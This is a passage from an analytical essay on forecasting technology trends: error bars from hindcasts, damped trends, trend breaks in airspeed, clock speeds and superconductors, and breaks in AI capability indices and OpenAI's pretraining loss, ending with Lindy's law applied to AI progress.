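Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to shocks that are correlated from one year to the next. If a bad year tends to bring another, shocks cancel out less and the errors grow. They set the correlation parameter to 0.63 because that value made the predicted errors match the real ones, but averaging direct estimates for the separate technologies gave only about 0.25. They could not establish that the model is correctly specified, and they think the true parameter probably differs between technologies. Still, this single adjustment fitted the errors at nearly all twenty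 horizons, which was not guaranteed.

Farmer and Lafond also found that when they lengthened the window of past data from 4 yearly changes to 16, forecast errors fell about as much as they should if each technology's rate of progress were constant. If rates changed over time, old data would mislead, and a forecaster might do better by using only recent years. Over a decade or two, the long-run average predicted better than the latest pace, though few series are long enough to test much longer windows.

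In the same data, technologies that improve faster are also noisier. The noise, K, is roughly four fifths of the yearly improvement, plus a little. So the uncertainty, measured in years of progress, is similar for fast and slow technologies. With twenty years of data, a ten-year forecast has a standard error of about three years of progress, or about four if shocks are correlated.

### An interval for solar panels

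In 2013 a solar module cost $0.82 per watt. Farmer and Lafond estimated its drift as −0.10 and its K as 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. For 2030, seventeen years ahead, the median forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15 per watt.

The noise term is 17 and the rate term is 17²/33, or 8.8. Their sum, multiplied by 0.15², gives an expected squared error of 0.58 and a standard error of 0.76. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or 1.49 on the logarithmic scale. In dollars, the interval runs from the median divided by 4.4 to the median multiplied by 4.4.

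| Forecast for 2030 | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Median price per watt | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| 95% interval | $0.03 to $0.67 | $0.02 to $1.13 |
| Chance that the price exceeds its 2013 level | 1% | 5% |

Farmer and Lafond published the forecast that allows for correlated shocks. The top of its interval is more than fifty times the bottom, so it includes both nearly free solar panels and panels that cost more than they did in 2013. A sound interval can be too wide to settle a decision, but readers given only the median would not have known how uncertain the forecast was. A forecaster who ignored the correlation would have put the chance of a price rise at a quarter of its proper value.

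Lafond and colleagues worked out the corresponding formula for Wright's law. The noise term is the same, but the rate term becomes

(T²/m) × r_f² / (r_p² + s²)

where r_p and r_f are the average growth rates of cumulative production in the past and the future, and s² is the variance of past growth. If production keeps growing at the same steady rate, the fraction equals 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If a new subsidy doubles the growth of production, the rate term quadruples. The forecaster then expects costs to fall faster but is also less sure how far, because production will soon exceed anything in the data. A large s² makes the forecast more precise, because an uneven production record is more informative.

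In the hindcasts, Wright's law did slightly better than a simple time trend at the longest horizons. But there were few forecasts to judge by, and a forecaster who also had to predict production could easily lose this small advantage.

### Models against experts

The usual alternative to extrapolating a trend is to ask experts. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) collected expert forecasts from structured surveys, made their own with four simple models starting from various past years, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. They could do this for six energy technologies.

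The models predicted costs better than the experts did. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the true cost much more often, mainly a sign that the experts' ranges were too narrow. The models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods were still too pessimistic, with medians above the actual cost for five of the six. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, so that costs fell faster than either history or expert opinion implied.

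This test was small, and its forecasts looked at most ten years ahead. The six technologies share policies, suppliers and customers, so they amount to fewer than six independent cases. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre, reports that the researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in general. Experts may also be the only source of forecasts for a technology too new to have data.

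Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, ran similar hindcasts for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs were within the 95% intervals. The electrolyzer forecasts were less accurate, but the cost record for electrolyzers was short and volatile, which made the intervals wide enough to allow for the larger errors.

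Way and colleagues also looked at 2,905 projections from large energy-economy models. The average projection was that the cost of solar systems would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, but it fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade. Extending the long-run decline in solar power's cost, roughly 10% a year, would have given a fall of 65%, which is also too small but much closer.

Such caution may be partly social. Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that a cost will fall by 80% in ten years. Mechanically extrapolating a trend avoids that pressure. Many of the energy models also assumed a minimum cost, and actual solar costs repeatedly fell below it. Experts have sometimes been too optimistic about cost, too. Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear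 power were too low by a factor of about three.

Extrapolating trends also avoids the difficult task of predicting which new technologies will succeed. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the breakthrough technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* had selected, and judged the forecasts poor. It recommends looking for technologies that are already improving quickly, as integrated circuits did for decades. This seems sensible, though we already know that integrated circuits turned out well.

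### Damped trends

General forecasting competitions give reason for more caution than the solar record suggests. Since the early 1980s, Spyros Makridakis and other researchers have run contests that test many methods on forecasting the withheld final values of the same data series, mostly business and economic figures. One lasting finding is that damping a trend, which means letting it fade as the forecast goes further ahead, often improves accuracy.

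If the estimated yearly change is b, an ordinary forecast T years ahead adds bT. A damped forecast adds

b × (φ + φ² + … + φ^T)

where φ is a number between 0 and 1. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed the method in 1985 and found that it improved accuracy on series from the first large competition, especially at longer horizons. In the M4 competition of 2018, which had 100,000 series, the damped version of a standard trend method had an average error of about 12.7%, against 13.8% for the undamped version.

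The error formula suggests one reason damping can improve forecasts. Someone who estimates a trend from a short series mistakes some noise for trend, and this adds a squared error that grows with the square of the horizon. Damping limits that error, and it also helps if trends in sales or prices tend to weaken.

Damping can change a technology forecast substantially. With φ = 0.9, seventeen years of damped progress equal only seven and a half years of ordinary progress, so the median solar forecast for 2030 would be $0.39 instead of $0.15. Total damped progress could also never exceed nine ordinary years' worth, so the forecast price would never fall below $0.33. With φ = 0.98, the 2030 forecast is $0.20. Choosing φ therefore means assuming how soon progress will run out, which the forecaster does not know.

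The evidence on whether damping improves technology forecasts is mixed. Farmer and Lafond found that at long horizons, real progress was slightly slower than they had forecast, which is the kind of error damping would reduce. Up to eleven years ahead, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Beyond that, there was some evidence of a real bias, but from much less data. Meng and colleagues found that progress was faster than their models forecast, so damping would have made those forecasts worse.

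The competitions provide little evidence about forecasts at this range, because their yearly series were forecast only about six years ahead and few resemble the steady exponential decline in the cost of chips or solar panels. Mild damping seems reasonable for a forecast of fifteen years or more when nothing else is known about the technology. A forecaster with data on similar technologies could instead move the estimated rate part of the way towards their average rate, which also corrects for noise but doesn't assume that progress must eventually stop.

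### Which technologies have a record

These tests can include a technology only if someone recorded its cost for years, and people mostly keep such records for products that succeed. Nagy and colleagues included everything they could find with at least ten years of unbroken data. Way and colleagues write that for the vast majority of technologies, costs have stayed roughly constant after adjusting for inflation. Carbon capture, for instance, has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use in oil fields.

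Extrapolation correctly predicts costs that stay flat, but it would fail for technologies that improved for a while and then stalled. Those technologies are also the most likely to be missing from the data, because their makers may have gone out of business and stopped publishing figures.

Farmer and Lafond's selection has a related weakness. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and corn. They judged significance on the full series, so a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies would pass. Farmer and Lafond reply that they wanted to study improving technologies. In ten thousand trials, they also removed a random half of the remaining 53 technologies, and the growth of the forecast errors kept the same shape. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few technologies, but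 removing cases at random can't reveal a bias that the whole collection shares. Lafond and colleagues concede that their own data, drawn from the published literature, probably have a strong sample bias.

The collection also covers a narrow range of technologies. Thirty-nine of the 53 are chemicals or metals, and only four are electronic hardware. Many of the chemical series stop by 1972 because they come from a book published that year, so the tests on them end before the 1973 oil shock, which raised the price of their raw materials.

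There is even less evidence about forecasts over long horizons. Only nine of the 53 series are long enough to test a forecast twenty years ahead from six years of data. They allow 121 such forecasts, 54 of them about American milk, which has by far the longest series. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall pattern, but reweighting cannot make up for the lack of technologies with long records. The forecasts within a series also overlap, so they are far from independent. Nagy and colleagues expect a simple time trend to do worse over longer periods, because information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long stretches.

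### Cost and capability

All these studies measure progress mainly by unit cost. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that no single number describes a technology. A computer has a speed, a size and a storage capacity, and a transistor on a modern chip is a very different product from one sold separately decades ago. Television sets have improved so much that their price greatly understates the progress.

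They answer that a crude measure makes forecasting harder, which makes regular trends all the more surprising. Farmer and Lafond similarly regard the accuracy of their forecasts as a lower bound on what better data would allow. This is a fair reply if the flaws in the measurements act like noise, but a flaw that grows steadily can produce a smooth and predictable series that describes the wrong thing.

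The reply also doesn't address when people will first be able to make something that does a new job, and better measurement of cost would not close that gap. Nagy and colleagues required each product to keep the same function throughout its series, which makes the costs comparable but limits their tests to how quickly people make existing products cheaper. For example, a forecaster in 1970 could have predicted the price of a transistor very well without being able to predict what people would do with a billion of them.

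### Using the record for a new case

The hindcasts are most useful for setting a forecast's error bars. If a technology has a measurable unit cost, has been getting cheaper for at least a decade, and resembles the ones in the database, a forecaster can extend its trend for ten years and have good evidence about how wrong the result is likely to be. That evidence comes mostly from other technologies, because fifteen or twenty data points from a single technology are too few to test whether its own error bars are reliable.

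Applying the hindcast results to a new technology assumes that it belongs to the same population as the technologies already tested. Nagy and colleagues' key postulate is that the costs of all technologies come from a generic process, with only the parameters differing between them. The hindcasts test that postulate on the technologies in the database. Extending it to a technology outside the database is a further induction, and thousands of forecasts about polystyrene and aluminium do not make that induction safer if the new technology differs in some way that matters.

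*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert and others, 2024) describes a method for estimating the learning rates of technologies with too little data of their own. The researchers asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customizing, which experts judge more reliably than future costs. They then assigned the technology a range of learning rates observed in others with similar features. When they checked the method against the histories of onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. The check covered only three technologies, all of which became common enough to have a history. But the method relies on specific similarities that people can examine, rather than just assuming that technologies are alike. Such similarities are the kind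 of local fact that Norton asks for.

Even with a well-chosen learning rate, forecasters must decide which experience to count. *The structure of technological learning* found that for electrolyzers, the same rate gives materially different forecasts depending on whether experience in one country or with one design is assumed to lower costs in other countries or for other designs. Several assumptions are defensible, and each implies a different view of what counts as the same technology.

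*From Sputnik to Starship* applies Wright's law to rockets, citing the law's good record for other technologies. It forecasts that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040 if the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year. That is the average growth rate since 2010, when costs also began to fall faster with experience. The hindcasts support using a curve of this kind for rockets, but they do not establish that the pace since 2010, which depends heavily on a few companies, will last until 2040.

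Schurz's argument that forecasters should follow the methods with the best record applies here too, but the record has to come from forecasts of the same kind. Trend lines have predicted the unit costs of established products well enough to be trusted over one or two decades. Hardly anyone has checked how accurately they predict measures of capability, or anything fifty years ahead.

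## How trends end or change speed, and how a change is recognised

Farmer and Lafond's error formula assumes that a technology keeps the same average rate of progress, with random shocks around it. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate or shape of the trend itself, and it can ruin a forecast even if the forecast allowed correctly for those shocks.

### The airspeed record

In 1913 the fastest aircraft flew at about 204 km/h. A propeller plane reached 755 km/h in 1939, and a jet reached 3,332 km/h in 1965. The record grew by a factor of 3.7 in the first 26 years and 4.4 in the next 26, or between 5% and 6% a year. Had the later rate continued, aircraft would have reached orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, around 2002. Instead, the American SR-71 spy plane raised the record to 3,530 km/h in July 1976, and no jet has beaten it since.

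A trend saturates when growth reaches a limit, as it did with aircraft speed. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the long rise in speed to three or four generations of technology, the last of which had no successor. Air heats up as it slows inside an engine, and at the SR-71's top speed it reached the compressor at around 400°C, close to the most the parts could withstand. An engineer could have worked out in 1965 that aircraft with this kind of engine would not get much faster.

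That calculation gives a limit for only one kind of engine, though. The X-15, a rocket plane released in flight from a bomber, had already reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. To predict that the jet record would stand for fifty years, a forecaster also had to judge that no government would pay for the next generation of aircraft, which depended on budgets and military needs.

### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes per second. Intel's first Pentium ran at 60 MHz in 1993, and a Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz in November 2004, so clock speeds had doubled about every two years. Intel had cancelled a 4 GHz version the month before. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts. If speeds had kept doubling at the earlier rate, it would have exceeded 3,500 GHz.

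The trend depended on a condition that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had described in 1974. The power a transistor uses is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size and lower the voltage in the same proportion. Capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the transistor can switch 1/0.7 times as fast. Power per transistor becomes

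0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7) = 0.49

The transistor's area also falls to 0.49 of its previous value, so a square centimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before while running 43% faster. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

Dennard scaling stopped working in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and lowering its switching threshold by about a tenth of a volt makes the leak roughly ten times larger. If the voltage stays the same while transistors shrink and clock speeds rise as before, power per transistor doesn't fall, and each generation doubles the heat from the same area. To limit the heat, chipmakers held clock speeds down.

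The break in clock speeds was not caused by a limit on speed itself. Transistors kept shrinking and the number per chip kept doubling for years, but manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. Someone who treated transistor count and speed as a single trend called "Moore's law" would have forecast the count correctly but overestimated the speed. People in the industry also failed to foresee the break, and their 2001 roadmap projected that clock speeds would pass 10 GHz by 2010.

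### Sudden jumps

A trend can also suddenly speed up. A superconductor carries current without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The highest known such temperature rose from 4 kelvins in 1911 to 23 in 1973, or about 0.3 a year. In 1986 a new class of ceramics raised it to about 35, and early in 1987 a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen raised it to 93. At the earlier rate, it would have reached 93 kelvins around the year 2200.

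The research group AI Impacts collected cases like this in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). It plotted the best performance achieved at each date for 37 technological trends, extended the earlier trend, and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, including the 1987 superconductor, the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. Another 53 jumps were smaller or depended more on how one drew the earlier trend.

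About a third of the trends had at least one of the large jumps. The chance for a new trend may be lower, because the researchers looked for trends with jumps and some of their records cover centuries. AI Impacts treats the share as an upper bound. Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes them look largest where that progress was slowest. A gain of 70 kelvins would have been much less remarkable if the record had been rising by 5 kelvins a year.

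Superconductors also show how easily a jump can be mistaken for a faster trend. The record temperature for superconductivity at normal pressure rose to about 135 kelvins by the mid-1990s, then hardly changed for the next 25 years. A forecaster in 1988 who fitted a new, steeper line would have expected room-temperature superconductors within a few years.

### Forecasts of a levelling-off that did not come

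Some official forecasters have made the opposite mistake by predicting slowdowns that did not happen. In its 2009 annual outlook, the International Energy Agency forecast that the world's solar capacity would grow 12% a year, from about 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. Capacity passed 244 gigawatts in 2016, after growing about 40% a year. Later outlooks repeated the error. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra in which each new forecast starts from the latest, higher figure for yearly installations and then stays nearly flat.

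The agency's main scenarios assumed that governments would keep their existing policies, and in 2009 most solar panels sold only with subsidies. The agency correctly saw that the trend depended on subsidies, but it overlooked that falling costs could replace them. This happened gradually, partly because the subsidies had paid for so much production.

The United Nations made a similar error with birth rates. South Korea's rate fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, while successive UN projections showed the decline stopping or reversing. In the 2010s the UN's statistical model projected that rates in low-fertility countries would move back towards a long-run average, because low rates had recovered in several European countries. South Korea's decline stopped in 2024, when the rate rose slightly, but this was many years later than the UN had projected.

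### Why shifts in level do the most damage

The UN's model had a weakness that the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry analysed in *Forecasting Economic Time Series* (1998), which examines why economic forecasts sometimes fail badly and in the same direction year after year. A model's equations may leave something out, for example, or its estimates may be imprecise, or its latest data may contain errors. Clements and Hendry concluded that most of these faults make forecasts less accurate without making them consistently too high or too low. Systematic failure, they found, comes mainly from an unforeseen shift in the average level of what is being forecast, because the model's forecasts keep returning to the old average.

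A simple model makes this visible. Suppose a quantity y tends to return to an average μ, closing a fraction 1 − ρ of the gap each year:

y_(t+1) = μ + ρ(y_t − μ) + noise

Now let both numbers change without the forecaster noticing, μ to μ* and ρ to ρ*. The error in next year's forecast is

(1 − ρ*)(μ* − μ) + (ρ* − ρ)(y_t − μ) + noise

The middle term comes from the change in ρ and is as likely to be positive as negative, because y was above μ about as often as below it before the shift. The first term comes from the shift in the average and always has the same sign.

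If a model has birth rates returning to an average of 1.5 children per woman, with ρ at 0.9, but the true average has fallen to 1.0, its forecast will be too high by only 0.05 for next year, too little to notice, and by 0.33 for ten years ahead. If the forecaster enters new data each year but keeps the assumed average at 1.5, every new projection will bend upwards again from a lower starting point, much like the UN's.

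For a technology that grows exponentially, the level that matters is the average growth rate. Farmer and Lafond estimated that solar module prices fell by about 10% a year, with typical yearly shocks of 0.15, both on the logarithmic scale. If the fall had slowed to 5% a year just after the forecast, the slowdown alone would have put a ten-year forecast off by 0.5, about as much as independent shocks typically would over the same period (0.47). At twenty years, the slowdown would contribute 1.0 and the shocks 0.67.

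Clements and Hendry recommend methods that recover quickly after such shifts, without claiming that anyone can foresee them. One such method is to start each forecast from the latest value, as Farmer and Lafond do, though this makes forecasts more erratic in calm periods. Quick recovery also helps explain why simple methods so often beat complex ones in forecasting competitions, because a complex model's forecasts keep returning to the old average after a shift.

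### Testing for a break

To recover from a break, a forecaster has to recognise it. The usual test compares one straight line through the data with two lines that join at a breakpoint, τ:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ) + noise

Here b is the slope before the break and c is the change in slope after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one because the extra parameters can absorb noise, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objected. We therefore test whether c is large compared with its standard error, the typical size of the c that noise alone would produce.

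Suppose, as a realistic example, that 15 AI systems come out evenly over five years while the time horizon doubles every seven months, or 1.7 times a year. In the sixth year, five more systems come out and the horizon doubles every four months, or three times a year. Each system lies about half a doubling off the line. With these 20 points, the standard error of c, the estimated change in growth rate, is 0.5 doublings a year. The real change is 1.3, so the estimate should be about 2.6 standard errors from zero.

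If the forecaster had named the date of the break in advance, a change of more than about 2.1 standard errors would be significant at the usual 5% level, and the near-doubling of the pace in this example would usually pass. But people mostly choose the date after looking at the graph, by finding where a bend fits best, so noise has many chances to produce one. If ten possible dates gave ten independent tests, at least one would pass by luck 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real rate of false alarms is lower, but it is still well above 5%. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated the threshold needed when the date comes from a search. For a change in one coefficient it is about 3 standard errors, which the change in this example would exceed only about one time in three.

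Another year with five more systems would cut the standard error to 0.24 and make the change clear. The main difficulty is therefore that so few of the 20 points come after the break, when forecasters most want to know whether the trend has changed. The points also provide less information than 20 independent points would, because systems from one company share methods and several systems may share one underlying model.

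According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024 based on only six systems, and data from later systems confirmed it.

A forecaster who waits for a test to pass will therefore recognise most real breaks a year or more late, but one who acts on every apparent bend will react to many that are only noise. Outside evidence can shorten the wait. Intel's cancellation of a chip in October 2004 was better evidence of a break in clock speeds than a statistical test on the speeds could have given at the time, and it also showed when the break occurred.

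### The 2024 break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many AI tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a break in this index, in METR's time horizons and in two other measures. The researchers ran hindcasts with eight kinds of curve and compared how well each predicted the next six months.

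Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate lines described the data best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for ordinary models.

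The fourth measure, which used machine-learning puzzles that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a single line. Reinforcement learning may have helped less on these puzzles. But the data included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a moderate break.

The trend in the best score across all companies can also change speed because the leading company's own trend does. The writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argued in late 2026 that the 2024 break was a speed-up at OpenAI, which then led the field long enough for its own trend to become the overall one. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and Anthropic then took over much of the lead.

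Epoch's scores support this, at least roughly. The table gives the average slope between the first and last model in each period.

| Company | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | GPT-4o, August 2024 (129.1) | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 (161.7) | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 (119.5) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (130.0) | 11 |
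| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (130.0) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.9) | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.9) | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (162.5) | 22 |

The first slope is very uncertain because the 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130. Still, Anthropic's pace barely changed in 2024 and rose sharply afterwards.

Two breaks in the field as a whole, a year apart, would suggest that progress keeps getting faster, whereas one speed-up per company, as each adopts large-scale reinforcement learning, suggests a change that spreads and then ends. In 2025 *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* likewise suggested that reinforcement learning was catching up with the scale of earlier training, and that if the effect ended soon, it would cause a one-time shift forward in the long-run trend of less than a year. By November 2026 time horizons were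 still doubling about every 3.6 months, so the catch-up, if that is what it is, has lasted longer than that estimate assumed.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026

A newer break concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), such as "chocolate" after "I really like". The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, averaged over a text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results, which correspond to typical probabilities of 40% and 47% for the correct token.

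*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two joined lines to these losses, with the breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years.

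The size of the change is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The size also depends on which models are included. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5 did in April 2026. A line through only the record-setting models, as in Moore's graph, would therefore place part of the improvement a year before the break.

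One explanation is that OpenAI fell behind and then caught up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) treats this as the default hypothesis. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. Once the company had solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements and use computing power that had been out of reach. On this account, neither slope represents the normal pace. The loss fell by an average of roughly 0.06 a year from GPT-3.5, at 0.99, to the model at 0.76, and on the same account it should return to about that rate when the backlog runs out.

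Measurement could also explain part of the break. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would be harder to predict, and an equally good model would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That would hide about two years of progress at the old rate and make the early line too flat. Correcting for it would cut the ratio from seven to roughly four, but would not explain why the loss fell so quickly in 2026, long after the switch. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. thezvi doubts that this accounts for the pattern.

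The third explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. The best evidence concerns Anthropic, which METR found was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher whose favoured explanation was a "non-AI factor", with the details redacted.

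dprkay also refitted METR's graph of Anthropic's models. With a one-time jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one instead of about double. Starting the faster trend ten weeks later made it 1.69 times. So even after granting a speed-up, its size depends on whether one also allows a jump, and a handful of models cannot settle that.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives a partial check. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's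 was nearly flat. This fits the catch-up explanation well, since a company that never stalled should show a smaller change in speed. The apparent speed-up at Anthropic means that a cause shared by both companies, such as help from AI, is still possible.

Measures of what the models can do had no matching break in early 2026, which is surprising if lower loss makes models more capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that about half of the progress in freely available models happens without a change in loss. If the other half came from lower loss and that part became seven times as fast, overall progress would be almost four times as fast. OpenAI's best score on Epoch's index would then have risen by more than 20 points between February and July 2026, but it rose by about 5.

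Pretraining loss and capability scores have not always changed together. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Each measure also has a break that hardly appears in the other, in 2024 for capability and in 2026 for loss. According to Techkoll, METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, so scores can rise while loss barely changes.

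If OpenAI was catching up, the fall in its loss should soon slow towards the long-run pace. If AI is speeding up research, the fall should continue or steepen, and it should become clearer at Anthropic and other companies with similar tools. OpenAI's unreleased internal model, which METR left out of its fit, has an even lower loss, so the fall had not stopped by November. This doesn't favour either explanation, because under either one the loss would fall steeply while the backlog lasts.

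## How long a trend will last when its causes are unknown

Whether OpenAI's pretraining loss keeps falling quickly depends on why the decline sped up, and the data fit more than one explanation. A forecaster who can't tell which is right could use only the trend's age. Under Lindy's law, the forecaster expects a process of unknown cause to last about as long again as it already has. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, traces the name to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who took it from a 1964 anecdote about comedians at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends the rule as the default for forecasting AI progress under "conditions of true ignorance".

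### Gott's argument

J. Richard Gott, later an astrophysicist at Princeton, visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Caves (2000) quotes his account of the visit in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. Nothing was special about the timing of the visit, so Gott treated it as a random moment in the Wall's life, with a 50% chance of being in the middle half. The Wall would then have between 24 years left, if a quarter of its life was over, and two years and eight months left, if three quarters was over. The Wall came down twenty years later, and Gott published the general argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

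Let t be the age of a process and r the fraction of its total life that has passed. If the present is a random moment in that life, r is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The process ends within s more years if its total life is shorter than t + s, which means that r is greater than t/(t + s). The chance of that is

P(ends within s years) = 1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

When s equals t, the chance is one half, which is Lindy's law.

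The rule justifies less confidence than most people have when they extend trend lines. In 1965 Moore had six years of data and forecast ten more years of growth at the same rate. The formula gives a 10/16, or 63%, chance that the trend would end within those ten years.

### A seven-year-old AI trend

In May 2026 Alexander applied the rule to AI, dating the current trend from 2019, the usual starting point of the "scaling era". The trend was then seven years old, so its chance of ending within two years was 2/9, or 22%. Its chance of lasting at least ten more years was 7/17, or 41%.

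Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years. Under this formula, seven years is the median remaining life, and the mean is infinite. To get the mean, we add up the chance that the trend is still going at each future date. After s more years, that chance is 7/(7 + s), which shrinks so slowly that the total grows without limit. The trend has a 1% chance of lasting at least another 693 years.

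Ord points out that a trend's median and mean remaining life cannot both equal its age. If the mean equals the age t, as in Mandelbrot's version, the chance of surviving s more years is (t/(t + s))². The AI trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years and a median remaining life of 2.9 years. Taken literally, "on average" therefore implies almost twice the risk that Alexander gives.

The 22% covers any change in the trend's rate or shape, including a speed-up, so it is not the chance of a plateau. METR's time horizons, for example, now double about twice as fast as they did from 2019 to 2025. The trend has ended if it was defined by its old doubling time, but not if it was defined as rapid progress.

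### Choosing a start date

Alexander describes 2019 as a somewhat arbitrary date. Other starting points give very different answers.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Even chance of ending by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest | 14 years | 13% | 2040 |
| June 2018, GPT-1 | 8 years | 20% | 2034 |
| 2019, the scaling era | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
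| September 2024, the first reasoning models | 20 months | 55% | early 2028 |

Alexander's own reasoning arguably favors the last row. Alexander explains that the median time until a trend with unknown causes changes shape should equal the time since its last change. Epoch AI dated one such change to September 2024.

A forecaster who doesn't know what causes a trend has few ways to determine when it began. The first data point is unreliable because it often reflects when people began measuring, or how far back they could test old systems. A statistical test for a break needs only the data, but it is slow to detect one and can give different dates for different measures. The result also depends on the choice of curve, since what looks like a break in an exponential may fit a hyperbola with no break at all.

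Averaging over start dates doesn't remove the problem either, because someone still has to choose the dates and the weights. Equal weights on 2012, 2019 and September 2024 give a 30% chance that the trend will end within two years.

In practice, people choose these dates because of what happened then. Researchers showed in 2012 how well large neural networks could work, companies began making language models much larger around 2019, and reinforcement learning produced reasoning models in 2024. These reasons are sensible, but they depend on knowing the causes of the trend. A forecaster who knows the causes can ask how much further each one can go, and the answer is more informative than how long ago it began.

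### Laplace's rule of succession

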